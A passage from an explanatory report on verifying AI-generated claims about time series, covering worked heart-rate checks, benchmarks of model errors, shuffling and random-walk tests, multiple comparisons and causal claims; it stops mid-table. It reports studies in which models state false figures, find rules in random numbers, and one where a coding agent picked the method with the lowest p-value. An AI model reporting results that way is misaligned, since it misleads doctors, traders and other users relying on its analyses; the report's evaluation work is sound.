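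The same mistake is easy to make with a long series of similar values, although the papers were not about time series. In one rationale that Chen and colleagues reproduce, TimeOmni-1 placed a peak of 3.27 at position 72. The series reaches 3.27 at position 100, and its value at position 72 is 0.23. Units need to be checked as carefully as positions, because the models in the *FAITH* test often dropped the word "million".

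A failed match doesn't prove that a claim is false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that certified a number only if the surrounding text pointed to the right source. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but they could also trace most of those it did not certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). If software can't match a claim to the data, a person should check the claim before calling it wrong.

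The digits in a claim are a good guide to how closely it must match the data. "Averaged 63" is right if the true average rounds to 63. A grading rubric in *LLaTiSA* (2026), a paper on time-series reasoning, accepts 5014.8 for a true value of 5014.835 unless the claim presents the figure as exact. A fixed percentage tolerance is less reliable. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a series jumps from 16.17 to 89.20, an increase of about 452%. The paper classes a reported increase of 470.4% as only partly correct, although that figure would pass a 5% tolerance.

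Checks on dates and times need a tolerance too. In one test, Sivalingam and colleagues accept a model's answer if it places the anomaly within two readings of its true position. A two-minute error rarely matters in a day of heart rates, but a two-day error could place a share's fall before the news that supposedly caused it.

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) sorts unverifiable claims about databases into three kinds, which also apply to time series. If a record contains only a patient's heart rates, "she slept poorly" is outside the data. "Her heart rate would have been lower if she had slept better" is counterfactual, because it describes something that didn't happen. "Her heart rate is worrying" is subjective, although a reviewer could check it if her doctor had set a limit.

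Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 models, and more than half labelled fewer than 55% of claims correctly. The models also had difficulty identifying claims that the evidence could neither support nor refute. Some systems still automate the last two steps. In *TS-Debate* (2026), for instance, reviewer models check other models' claims by looking up values and running short programs. Anyone who uses such a system should check separately whether the data are sufficient to judge each claim.

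### Twelve weeks of resting heart rates

A smartwatch records these weekly averages of a user's resting heart rate, in beats per minute:

62, 61, 63, 62, 64, 63, 62, 65, 63, 62, 64, 63

A model might generate these two sentences, which contain seven claims: "Your resting heart rate rose steadily by 5% over the twelve weeks because of poor sleep. It peaked in week 12 and averaged 64."

| Claim | Calculation | Result | Label |
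|---|---|---|---|
| The rate ended higher than it began | Week 12 minus week 1 | 63 − 62 = 1 | Supported |
| The increase was 5% | (63 − 62) / 62 | 1.6% | Contradicted |
| The rise was steady | Direction of the 11 weekly changes | 4 rises, 7 falls | Contradicted |
| The rate peaked in week 12 | Highest of the 12 values | 65, in week 8 | Contradicted |
| The average was 64 | 754 / 12 | 62.8 | Contradicted |
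| The user slept poorly | None possible | No sleep data | Unverifiable |
| Poor sleep caused the rise | None possible | No sleep data | Unverifiable |

The only supported claim is that the rate ended higher than it began, and the difference is a single beat. (Whether so small a rise is more than chance is a question for the next section.)

A fair reviewer should ask whether another reasonable calculation would give 5%. The average rises from 62 in the first four weeks to 63 in the last four, which is again 1.6%. A straight line fitted through all twelve values rises by about 2.4%. The rise from 62 in week 1 to 65 in week 8 is 4.8%, so the model may have measured the change up to the peak and attributed it to the whole period.

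A careless check would miss the false average. The value 64 appears in the data twice, in weeks 5 and 11, so a search would find it. It also falls within the 5% tolerance that *CaTS-Bench* used for averages. In this series, that tolerance runs from 59.7 to 66.0, so any of the twelve readings would pass as the average.

Asking the user for sleep data would be premature because there is hardly a rise to explain. A corrected report might read: "Your resting heart rate varied between 61 and 65, averaged 62.8, and ended the twelve weeks one beat per minute higher than it began. These data do not include sleep measurements."

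### "Steadily", "sharply" and "recently"

Some words in a claim can't be checked with a single calculation. For these, a reviewer can write down two or three reasonable definitions before calculating anything. The data support the claim if it holds under all of them and contradict it if it fails under all of them. If the results differ, the claim is unverifiable as written, and the reviewer should ask for a number instead.

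A strict definition of "rose steadily" allows no falls, which is too demanding for a noisy measurement such as heart rate. A looser one requires only that averages over longer periods keep rising. The four-week averages in the example are 62.0, 63.5 and 63.0, so the rate did not rise steadily even by the looser definition. The *LLaTiSA* rubric also rejects a description that treats a short fluctuation as a trend in the whole series, such as a claim that the rate was rising based only on the jump from week 7 to week 8.

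Whether a series fell "sharply" depends on what the fall is compared with. For *SlopeSeeker*, Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) asked people recruited through an analytics company's mailing list to match words with arrows at different angles. Adding "sharply" to a word such as "falling" typically multiplied the angle by 1.5, "quickly" by 1.3, "gradually" by 0.6 and "slowly" by 0.4.

These multiples describe how a line looks, which depends on the chart as well as the data. A line that climbs at 45 degrees on a square chart climbs at about 18 degrees on a chart three times as wide as it is tall. Names for shapes are even less precise. In another experiment by Bendeck and colleagues, participants labelled the same shape "valley", "trough", "spike" and "crash".

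Comparing numbers is safer. The heart rate rose by three beats in week 8, while the median weekly change, up or down, was one beat. The rise was therefore sharp for this series, but it may be too small to matter medically. "It rose by three beats in week 8, the largest weekly change" is more informative and avoids disagreement over what counts as sharp.

A statement about a "recent" change needs a starting date. The heart rate fell from 64 to 63 over the last week, rose from 62 to 63 over the last two weeks, and fell from 65 to 63 over the last four. Without that date, a model's statement that "your heart rate has risen recently" could be right or wrong.

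### Ten errors to look for

*ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful checklist of ten error types, drawn from summaries of 20 time-series charts. GPT-4, Claude 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each summarized every chart, given its data table and specification. The 80 summaries contained 199 errors in 1,083 sentences. The last column of the table suggests a check for each error type.

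| Error | Share of the 199 errors | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rise described as a fall, or the reverse | 22.1% | Compare the start and end of the stated period |
| Important fluctuations or whole series left out | 22.1% | Compare the report with a list of expected facts |
| An ordinary value or local peak presented as the highest or lowest | 12.6% | Find the maximum and minimum of the whole series |
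| A vague or pointless description, such as "some countries grow faster" | 12.1% | Ask which series, which period and how much |
| Several series mixed up, or their relation misdescribed | 10.0% | Repeat the calculation for each series separately |
| A small change described as "significant" | 9.1% | Compare it with other changes in the data |
| The wrong start or end of a trend | 4.0% | Locate the turning points |
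| A cycle that doesn't exist | 3.5% | Look for a repeat at the stated interval |
| A wrong number | 3.0% | Recalculate it |
| A fluctuating series called stable, or the reverse | 1.5% | Calculate the volatility over the stated period |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the shares describe older models. Omissions and vague descriptions make up about a third of the total and are not hallucinations as this report defines them. Wrong numbers were rare, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models avoiding statements that required calculation. A current model that runs code will probably include many more figures, so checking numbers shouldn't be a reviewer's lowest priority.

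### Correcting a summary before anyone reads it

Wang and colleagues also built ChartInsighter, a GPT-4-based system designed to prevent these errors. An analysis program first splits each series at its main highs and lows, merges neighbouring stretches that vary little, and calculates the maximum, minimum and volatility of each stretch. GPT-4 then describes the series from these results.

If the chart has several series, GPT-4 writes three descriptions of how they relate and keeps the most consistent one. Another analysis module checks whether the lines cross and which is higher in each period. It also matches loose phrases about time to dates in the data. GPT-4 then drafts a summary and adds missing findings, usually over two or three rounds.

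Splitting a series into segments can lead GPT-4 to mistake the highest value in one segment for the highest overall. In the heart-rate example, it might look at weeks 9 to 12 and report week 11's value of 64 as the peak of the whole series. A final self-consistency step checks for this error and for exaggerated words such as "significant". GPT-4 picks out suspect sentences, analyzes the relevant data again, and rewrites any that don't match the new analysis. In one summary, it found that a reported maximum of 1.48 should have been 3.38.

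On 75 charts, ChartInsighter made 0.14 errors per sentence, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4 alone and 1.63 for VL2NL, an earlier system. The comparison tested ChartInsighter as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the self-consistency step contributed. Omissions counted as errors and were common in GPT-4's summaries, so part of the gain probably came from including more rather than making fewer false statements.

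The error counts also depend on the charts and on who classifies the errors. In the earlier test, the four models, including GPT-4, averaged 0.18 errors per sentence, far below the 0.48 for GPT-4 alone. The researchers classified the errors in that test themselves, while six recruited participants classified those for the 75 charts.

One line of code can check a maximum, an average or a percentage more quickly and reliably than a second analysis by the same model, which can repeat the first mistake. Comparing repeated analyses (self-consistency) is more useful for wording that code can't judge by itself, such as whether "sharp" suits a decline when another line on the same chart falls far more steeply.

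### Half the claims, but few whole rationales

Chen and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the rationales of TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, as the judge. It split each rationale into individual claims about the series, merged duplicates and labelled each claim using only the data. It also assessed each rationale as a whole, without seeing the correct answer to the question.

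| Measure | What has to be right | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | Each claim, counted separately | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| Rationales grounded in the data | The stated facts in the whole rationale | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Rationales with valid reasoning | Every key step, taking the stated facts as true | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Rationales that match the final answer | Only the agreement between the rationale's conclusion and the answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

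The gap between the first two rows arises mostly because a rationale makes several claims, and one false claim is enough to keep it from being entirely true. If half of all claims are true and errors are independent, a rationale with three claims is entirely true 12.5% of the time, and one with five claims about 3% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since one misreading can lead to several false claims, but longer rationales still have more chances to include a false claim.

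The figures in the last row are much higher because the test is much easier. A rationale passes if it argues for the model's answer, even if the facts, the reasoning and the answer are all wrong. TimeOmni-1 often failed even this test. In the case of the misplaced peak, its rationale supported the correct option, A, but its final answer was B.

To validate the judge, a person labelled 240 of the claims and 100 of the rationales without seeing the judge's labels, the correct answers or the name of the system. The person and the judge agreed on 95.8% of the claims (0.92 after correcting for chance). For the rationales, they agreed on 98% of the verdicts on grounding, 89% on reasoning and 94% on the match with the final answer. These figures measure agreement on labels, so they don't show whether the judge missed any claims when it split the rationales.

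The judge was instructed to skip claims about outside matters that the series could not verify. It would have ignored "because of poor sleep", so the rate of about 50% does not measure how often the models gave unsupported causes. Both models are also small, so a leading commercial model may do much better.

Evaluators should give both the share of claims that are supported and the share of reports with no false claims. Developers can use the share of supported claims to see whether a model is improving, but a doctor or trader who reads a whole report needs to know how likely it is to contain a false claim. If 95% of claims were true and the errors fell at random, 64% of reports with 20 claims would contain at least one false claim.

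### Real claims and the choice of dates

In the examples so far, the reviewer already has the right series, but fact-checkers often have to find it first. The *TSVer* benchmark by Strong and Vlachos tests this with 304 real claims and a collection of 400 yearly series from the website Our World in Data. For each claim, a model has to choose the relevant series, countries and years, then give a verdict and a justification.

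Strong and Vlachos tested models on 280 claims, after setting aside 24 others as examples for the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 63.57% of the claims, GPT-5.2 on 62.86% and Mistral Large on 62.14%, a difference of only four claims between the highest and lowest scores. About 54% of all the claims were false, so a system that called everything false would have scored only about ten points lower than Gemini. The newest models in the test date from December 2025, and current ones may do better.

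The models did worse at choosing the evidence. Strong and Vlachos score this choice by multiplying two measures, one for picking the right series and one for the overlap between the years the model chose and those the annotators chose. Gemini again had the best average, 27.87 out of 100.

The measure heavily penalizes unneeded series and missing years. Suppose the annotators used one series from 1990 to 2020, and a model picks that series plus one it doesn't need, and looks only at 2005 to 2020. It scores 0.67 for the series, because half of its selection was unnecessary, and 0.52 for the years, because it covered 16 of the 31. Multiplying the two gives a score of 34 out of 100. Gemini retrieved almost ten series per claim, which must have lowered its score.

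Even so, the results suggest that reviewers should concentrate on the choice of variable and period. That choice can determine whether a claim is judged true, as it did for Boris Johnson's claim about emissions, and checking the arithmetic won't show that the choice was poor.

People find this work difficult too. Strong and Vlachos asked annotators which of up to five numerical statements about each claim, written by GPT-4o, were true. The annotators agreed less on these selections (0.61) than on verdicts (0.77). If a statement is important, two people should label it separately.

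### True statements that mislead

A report can pass every check above and still mislead. The heart-rate data support both "the rate rose 6.6% between week 2 and week 8" and "the rate fell 4.6% in the two weeks after its peak". The rate was nearly flat over the twelve weeks, so a reader who saw only one of these statements would get a false impression.

A reviewer can detect such selection by repeating the calculation with other dates. The twelve weeks form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later week, and only six show a rise of 4.5% or more. If a model reports one of the six, it should explain why it chose those dates. Some choices have a good reason, such as the start of a new medicine, and the reviewer can check that the reason appears in the model's input. Reviewers of whole reports should also use the cherry-picking label from Strong and Vlachos, because labeling the statement "supported"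 would hide the problem.

Omissions are harder to find because there is no statement to check. If a summary of a month of glucose readings gave the correct daytime average and range but left out a night when glucose fell dangerously low, every claim in it would still be supported by the data.

One way to measure omissions is to compare the model's report with one written by a person. For the justifications in *TSVer*, Strong and Vlachos used another model to split both texts into single facts and check each fact against the other text. They measured the share of the model's facts that the human text supported, and the share of the human's facts that the model's text supported, which falls when the model leaves something out. Gemini scored 47.36 out of 100 on the two measures combined. This method needs a human text for every case, and it penalizes a model for including a true and relevant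 fact that the person didn't mention.

A short list is more practical for everyday use. Before reading the model's report, the reviewer writes down what any report on the series should include, such as the latest value, the highest and lowest values, the largest change, any gaps in the data, and any reading beyond a limit the doctor or risk manager set. Software can calculate all of these from the file. A reviewer who reads the report first is more likely to check only what it mentions.

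## Testing whether a reported pattern is more than chance

In the last example, the user's resting heart rate was one beat per minute higher in week 12 than in week 1, so the claim "your resting heart rate is rising" passed the arithmetic check. But a user who reads that claim will expect the rise to continue, and one beat is little evidence that it will. Heart rates vary a little from week to week, so week 12 will often be higher than week 1 even if nothing about the user's health changes.

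Five random numbers can also fit an exact rule. A computer drew the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 at random between 1 and 99, yet the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, and the fourth is 24 more than the second. The first, third and fifth numbers are evenly spaced in about one in 200 such series, and the second and fourth always differ by some amount. Someone who tries enough kinds of rule will find one that fits. The rule above predicts that the sixth number will be 72, which a random draw would match one time in 99.

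### What models find in random numbers

That series comes from Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, named after Francis Bacon's term for the human habit of seeing more order than there is. They prepared 724 series of whole numbers. Some followed simple rules (8, 9, 10, 11, 12, for example), others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one, and 100 were random with no restriction. They gave five models five numbers from each series and asked them to "explain the regularity" in one sentence. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, graded all 3,620 answers and accepted any rule that did not contradict the numbers.

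All five models explained every evenly spaced series correctly. On the 100 random series, only 12.8% of their answers identified the numbers as random.

| Model | Said "random" | Gave a rule that held | Gave a rule that failed | Said "random" when the prompt allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28 | 24 | 48 | 87 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 29 | 57 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 14 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 92 | 83 |
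| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 |

The last column shows how much the answers depended on the prompt. The original prompt assumed that a regularity existed. When Ishikawa and colleagues added that the model could call a series random if it found no significant regularity, 75.8% of answers did so. The models still explained nearly all the simple series correctly. But o4-mini also called 59 of 100 nearly regular series random, although only one number in each was off by one. The grading counted those answers as acceptable, but a model that rejects a pattern because of one odd reading would miss real cycles in noisy data.

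Ishikawa and colleagues used series of five numbers because four or fewer are too easy to explain and six or more make the randomness more obvious. But some rule always fits five numbers, since a fourth-degree polynomial can pass through any five points. This is a fair defense of the 24 answers in which o3 gave a rule that held, but it doesn't excuse the 48 rules that o3 rejected as the grader. For the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3's rule was to reverse the digits of each number, then alternately add and subtract 29. This works for the first step, since 45 + 29 = 74, but the second gives 47 − 29 = 18 instead of 24.

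These 48 cases don't prove that o3 knew its rules were false when it gave them, because the grading prompt stated how each series had been generated and the original prompt did not. The grader also made a mistake in a trial on 21 answers that the researchers had labelled themselves, rejecting a rule that they had accepted.

### Newer models and longer series

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, ran a related test with newer models and much longer series. Each model received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight other series that might help predict them, and it could write and run code. It then had to conclude whether its best forecast would beat simply predicting the average of past returns. The instructions allowed it to answer that no forecast would.

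In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted the returns. GPT-6.1 Sol still reported a winning forecast for 16% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 34%, the open model Qwen3-32B for 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra for 44%. A conventional statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave a false alarm on 8% of the same datasets. Giving the models more data and allowing them to find nothing was not enough to prevent false patterns.

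The commercial models could tell signal from noise, but they accepted weaker evidence than the conventional test. When one of the eight series did predict returns weakly, explaining 1% of their variation, Opus reported a winning forecast 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the test. When Liu loosened the test to give as many false alarms as each model, none of the three commercial models was clearly better or worse than the test, but Qwen was clearly worse.

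The models' conclusions also depended on how earlier research was described in the prompt. In a separate experiment, the three commercial models received prompts with an added sentence, stating either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that success was very unlikely. Opus reported a winning forecast in 61% of cases with the encouraging sentence and 32% with the discouraging one, and Terra in 87% and 34%. A reviewer should trust a reported seasonal effect less if the prompt included a sentence such as "we believe there is a seasonal effect here".

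### A comparison with people

People also see patterns in noise, so a firm that replaces an analyst with a model needs to know which of them does it more. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on each of three tasks. In the investment task, participants read 24 statements about a large company (16 positive) and 12 about a small one (8 positive). Two thirds were positive for each company, so neither had the better record. People chose the small company 40% of the time and the models 31% on average. The models ranged from 6% (GPT-3.5) to 66% (a small Gemma model), with GPT-5 at 9%. GPT-5.2, the newest of the nine, chose it 43% of the time, slightly closer to an even split than people did.

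The models were given text in this task, so the results don't show how they read a price series. A preference for the large company also may not be an illusion, because 24 statements are firmer evidence of a good record than 12. Mai and colleagues tried to rule this out by making the large company's record slightly worse, with 64% positive statements instead of 67%. GPT-4o then chose the small company 35% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 41% of the time, but the difference in records is easy to overlook.

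The models' tendency was clearer when people and models rated how strongly two events in a story were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain". When the stories gave no decisive evidence, people averaged 4.3, the nine models 5.4 and GPT-5.2 6.2. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, so it responded to evidence but overrated the connection when there was little.

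### A shuffling test, step by step

A short program can reliably test whether a pattern is more than chance by comparing the data with a null model, in which the pattern does not exist. Neither a language model nor a person can reliably judge this by eye.

1. Express the pattern as one number, called a statistic. For "the heart rate rose", this could be week 12 minus week 1, or the slope of a line fitted through all the weeks.
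2. Choose a null model. The simplest one assumes that the same readings could have come in any order.
3. Use it to generate several thousand artificial series, in this case by shuffling the readings.
4. Calculate the same statistic for each artificial series.
5. Count how many artificial series give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. Add one to this count and one to the number of series, so that the real series is included, then divide. The result is the p-value.
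6. Compare the p-value with a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%.

Shuffling keeps the values but destroys any pattern that depends on their order, as *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) explains. For the first statistic, the possible results can be counted by hand. The twelve heart rates form 132 possible pairs of a first and a last week, and 53 of those pairs show a rise, so shuffling would produce a rise of one beat or more 40% of the time. The slope of the fitted line is a better measure of a trend because it uses all twelve readings, but about one shuffle in six gives a line at least as steep, up or down. The data give little reason to believe in a trend.

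The same test can also show that a series contains a pattern. *Mood dynamics in bipolar disorder* compared eight patients' mood records with shuffled copies, using a statistic that measures how closely each reading resembles earlier ones. Seven records differed from their copies but the eighth did not, so a model that described how that patient's mood developed over time would have been describing noise.

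*Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) gives two cautions that apply to any such test. A high p-value does not prove the null model correct, because a real trend may be too small to detect in twelve readings. The right label for the claim "your heart rate is trending upward" is therefore "unverifiable", not "contradicted". A low p-value shows only that the null model fits badly, which may have several causes. For instance, a new watch could produce the same result as a change in the heart.

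### When shuffling gives the wrong answer

Shuffling assumes that the readings are independent of each other. This is roughly true of the weekly heart rates, but in many series neighbouring values are alike (autocorrelation). Tomorrow's share price will be close to today's, and a patient's temperature at noon will be close to the reading at 11 a.m. *Surrogate time series*, a paper on generating artificial series for such tests, notes that independence is not an interesting null model for most time series. Rejecting it may show only that neighbouring values are alike.

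The coin-toss series from the start of this report shows how badly this can mislead. The values were 101, 102, 101, 102, 103, 104, 103, 104, and a fitted line rises by 0.43 per toss. The eight values can be arranged in 2,520 different orders, and only 26 of them give a line at least as steep, up or down. The p-value is therefore 1%, which looks like strong evidence of a trend, although the series came from a fair coin.

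The right null model is a random walk in which each step is a coin toss. Eight tosses can come up in 256 ways, and 80 of these produce a trend line at least as steep as the reported one, so the p-value is 31%. Shuffling the values almost never produces such a line because it breaks up the runs of similar values that a random walk naturally creates.

For a share price, a program can simulate a random walk from the data. It gives each daily change a plus or minus sign at random, then adds the changes one by one to the original starting price. The artificial prices move by the same amounts as the real ones but have no built-in direction. Shuffling the changes without altering their signs would not work for testing a claim about the total rise, because every artificial series would end at the same price as the real one.

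Heart rates and glucose levels usually vary around a typical level instead of drifting like a random walk. For such series, a program can shuffle blocks of neighbouring readings while keeping the order within each block. To test a model's claim that a patient's heart rate rose over a month of hourly readings, the program can shuffle whole days. This preserves the fall each night and the similarity between one hour and the next, but destroys any trend across the month. Each block must be long enough to preserve most of the similarity between neighbouring readings. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* describes how shuffling blocks can create artificial jumps where they join. The method is therefore a poor choice for testing a claim about sudden jumps.

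The null model has to remove the reported pattern and keep as much of the data's other structure as possible. For example, shuffling whole days cannot test a claim that heart rate falls every night, because every shuffled series would still contain the nightly fall.

| Reported pattern | Statistic | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| A share is in an upward trend | Slope of a fitted line | Random walk built from the daily changes, with random signs |
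| Heart rate rose over a month of hourly readings | Average of the last week minus average of the first | Shuffle whole days |
| Sales peak in the fourth quarter | Fourth-quarter average minus the average of the others | Shuffle the quarters within each year |
| Two shares move together | Correlation between their daily changes | Shuffle blocks of changes in one series only |

### Two random walks that appear related

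Autocorrelation causes even more trouble when a model compares two series. In *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026) reproduce a well-known joke chart in which burglary rates follow the distance between Neptune and the Sun. In their simulations, smooth series matched by chance far more often than rough ones.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often a standard test finds a relationship between unrelated time series. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and fitted a regression, a line that predicts one series from the other, to each pair. At the 5% level, about 5 of the 100 tests should have indicated a relationship by chance, but 76 did. When they used five unrelated random walks to predict a sixth, 96 did.

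A standard test treats 50 prices as 50 independent observations, but in a random walk each price is mostly determined by the one before it. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* compares testing a single pair of autocorrelated series to asking whether diabetes and vision loss are related based on one patient.

Granger and Newbold recommended analyzing the changes from one value to the next. When they did this with the pairs of random walks, the false relationships fell from 76 in 100 to 8. They also cited a study of British consumption between 1947 and 1962, in which the money supply and independent spending, including government spending, seemed to explain 99% of the variation. When the same study used yearly changes instead, the two explained none of it.

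If a model reports that a share "closely follows the oil price", a reviewer should therefore calculate the correlation between the daily changes as well as between the prices. Granger and Newbold did not consider this a universal cure, and suggested analyzing both and interpreting the results together. A relationship that survives is still not evidence of cause. (Granger also gave his name to a test of whether one series helps to predict another, which the next section covers.)

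### The arithmetic of many looks

All these tests assume that someone chose the pattern before looking at the data. The shop in the first section had its highest sales in the fourth quarter of both years. If the order of the quarters were random, that would happen one time in 16. But a model asked to "describe any patterns" would have reported a peak in any quarter, and the chance that the same quarter is highest in both years is one in four.

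The risk of reporting a false pattern grows quickly with the number of patterns tested. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no pattern. If an agent runs 100 independent tests on pure noise, it should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false patterns. The chance that all 100 tests find nothing is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one false pattern is 99.4%. A report that mentions only the strongest of the 100 results will look convincing, even though the data is noise.

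The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests a 5% threshold becomes 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests below 5%. In an earlier example, an agent compared glucose readings in three ways and reported only the comparison that showed a difference. Suppose that comparison had a p-value of 3%. It would pass the 5% threshold as a single test, but it fails the corrected threshold of 1.7% for three comparisons. The correction also rejects more real patterns.

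The correction works only if the reviewer knows how many tests the agent ran, so the log of its programs is useful here too. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 sometimes found a strong relationship in data even though the researchers had shuffled the columns to remove any. In some of these cases, the agent had tried several methods and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

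Repeated analyses produce fewer false alarms when they resemble one another. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models ten rounds to analyze simulated experiments in which a treatment had no effect. The models reported a false effect in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.5% for their first analysis. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, but the models were adjusting one analysis of the same data. Neither this experiment nor the one by Rewolinski and colleagues used time series.

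Telling a model to make the correction itself can reduce false alarms but also make it miss more real patterns. Liu added a sentence telling the three commercial models to report a winning forecast only if it would pass at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". False alarms fell from 34% to 3% for Opus, from 20% to 0% for Sol and from 41% to 1% for Terra. But detection of the weak real predictor also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. Applying the correction with a fixed program is more predictable than leaving the strictness to the model.

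### Checking the pattern on data the model has not seen

Counting tests is impractical when a model has explored the data freely before proposing a pattern. The reviewer can instead hold back the later part of the series, have the model search the earlier part and state one pattern precisely, and then test that pattern on the held-out data. The reviewer then runs only one test on the held-out data, however many patterns the model tried on the earlier part.

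The test data must come later than the data the model searched. If the reviewer held back random days, most would lie next to days the model had seen, and autocorrelation would make the test too easy. With a long series, the reviewer can repeat the check, a form of cross-validation. For example, the model searches the first 12 months and the reviewer tests the next three, then the model searches the first 15 months and the reviewer tests the three after that. A real pattern should hold in most of the test periods.

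Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, shows that a pattern can fail on new data. GPT-4.1, an older model, proposed 100 strategies for trading US shares, using prices from 2017 to 2021. Gencay measured them by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. The best strategy scored 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares. In the held-out years from 2022 to 2025, its ratio fell to 0.18. It gained 4.7% in total, while holding the shares gained 40.8%. Before anyone looked at the later years, the strategy had already failed a test that corrected for the number of strategies tried.

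A profit in the held-out period doesn't prove that a strategy found a real pattern. In another of Gencay's tests, a strategy that chose its investments at random gained 23% over nine held-out years. The result still has to beat a null model or a simple alternative. Holding data back also doesn't catch a strategy that uses information from the future. Gencay deliberately included one that used the next day's returns, and it did even better in the held-out years than in the earlier ones.

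A language model may also have been trained on data from the held-out years. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) have a model propose ways of ranking shares, and a fixed test that the model can't alter decides which to accept. In live use, the test avoids the training problem by using only market data that appear after the model has submitted each proposal. In a ten-year replay of historical Chinese share prices, this test accepted 2.6 to 4.9 times fewer false patterns from language models than three laxer tests did, though the models may have been trained on some of the outcomes. The test is also slow, taking about 500 trading days, or two years, to accept a real pattern.

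Confirming a small effect takes a lot of new data. In Liu's experiment, a standard test on 360 held-out months (30 years) kept false alarms to 5% or less but detected the weak real predictor only 25–28% of the time for the commercial models. A hospital can't wait that long to confirm a pattern. A ten-second ECG is too short to hold part of it back for testing, so a doctor would take a second recording instead.

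For larger effects, a few weeks may be enough. Suppose a model looks at two months of glucose readings and reports that a patient's level is higher on Mondays. The reviewer can write down the claim, wait for the next eight Mondays, and compare each with the median of the other days that week. If Mondays are no different, each is as likely to fall below the median as above it. Seven or more of the eight would then exceed it only 3.5% of the time, so that result would be fair evidence for the claim. Six would not be enough, because chance alone produces six or more 14% of the time.

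## Testing a causal claim

Suppose the glucose pattern passes that test because the patient's level is above the median on all eight new Mondays. A model may then add that large Sunday dinners cause the rise. The eight Mondays are no evidence for this, because the readings would look the same if the cause were poor sleep on Sunday nights, or a sensor that the patient replaces every Sunday and that reads high on its first day.

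A causal claim asserts more than that one thing followed another, or that two things moved together. "Sunday dinners raise her Monday glucose" means that if she had eaten less on Sunday and nothing else had been different, her Monday readings would have been lower. The effect is the difference between two values:

effect = value with the cause − value without it

A time series contains only one of these values. If she ate the dinner, nobody measured the glucose level she would have had without it. Every method in this section estimates that missing value from other days, other patients, other shares or earlier data in the same series, and the causal claim can be no more reliable than that estimate.

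### Rival explanations

When news is frequent, coincidences are more likely than they seem. Suppose a company appears in the news on one trading day in four, and the news has no effect on its share price. A model that accepts any story from the day of a fall or the two days before as the cause will assign a false cause to 58% of falls (1 − 0.75³).

Two series can also move together because something else affects both. An infection can raise a patient's heart rate and disturb her sleep, and a model that receives only those two series may write that poor sleep raised her heart rate. A model may also reverse cause and effect. If a patient walks less in the week her back pain gets worse, it may attribute the pain to inactivity, although the pain may have made her walk less. Similarly, it may attribute a fall in a company's share price to news coverage, although newspapers often write about a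 company because its share price has fallen.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot. It is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Blood pressure varies from visit to visit, so a doctor who picks out patients with high readings will pick many of them on a day when chance pushed the reading up. On average, the next reading will be:

expected next reading = mean + r × (first reading − mean)

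Here r is the test-retest correlation, which measures how closely repeated readings from the same people agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a patient's first reading is 160, the mean is 130 and r is 0.6, the expected next reading is 130 + 0.6 × 30 = 148. Her blood pressure should fall by 12 points without any treatment.

Suppose she starts a medicine after the first reading and returns with a reading of 146. A model may report that the medicine lowered her blood pressure by 14 points, but the drop is only 2 points more than the expected fall. Chance could easily produce a 2-point gap. If readings across patients have a standard deviation of 15, second readings have a standard deviation of 12 around their expected value (15 × √(1 − 0.6²)).

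The same thing happens with any treatment that people start at the worst point of an illness. Averaging several readings before treatment reduces the problem. If the average of three readings is 160, and any two readings have a correlation of 0.6, the expected next reading is about 154.5. The calculation predicts an average and is a poor guide to any one patient, so it can't show that the medicine failed. Patients who had equally high first readings but no treatment would be a better comparison.

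### How readily models infer a cause

Models often report an effect when the data show none. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested this with a task psychologists use on people. They wrote 1,000 lists, each with 20 to 100 cases such as "Patient 1 did not take the pill and recovered". In every list, recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. Three models rated how effective the treatment was, from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

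| Model | Average rating | Ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|
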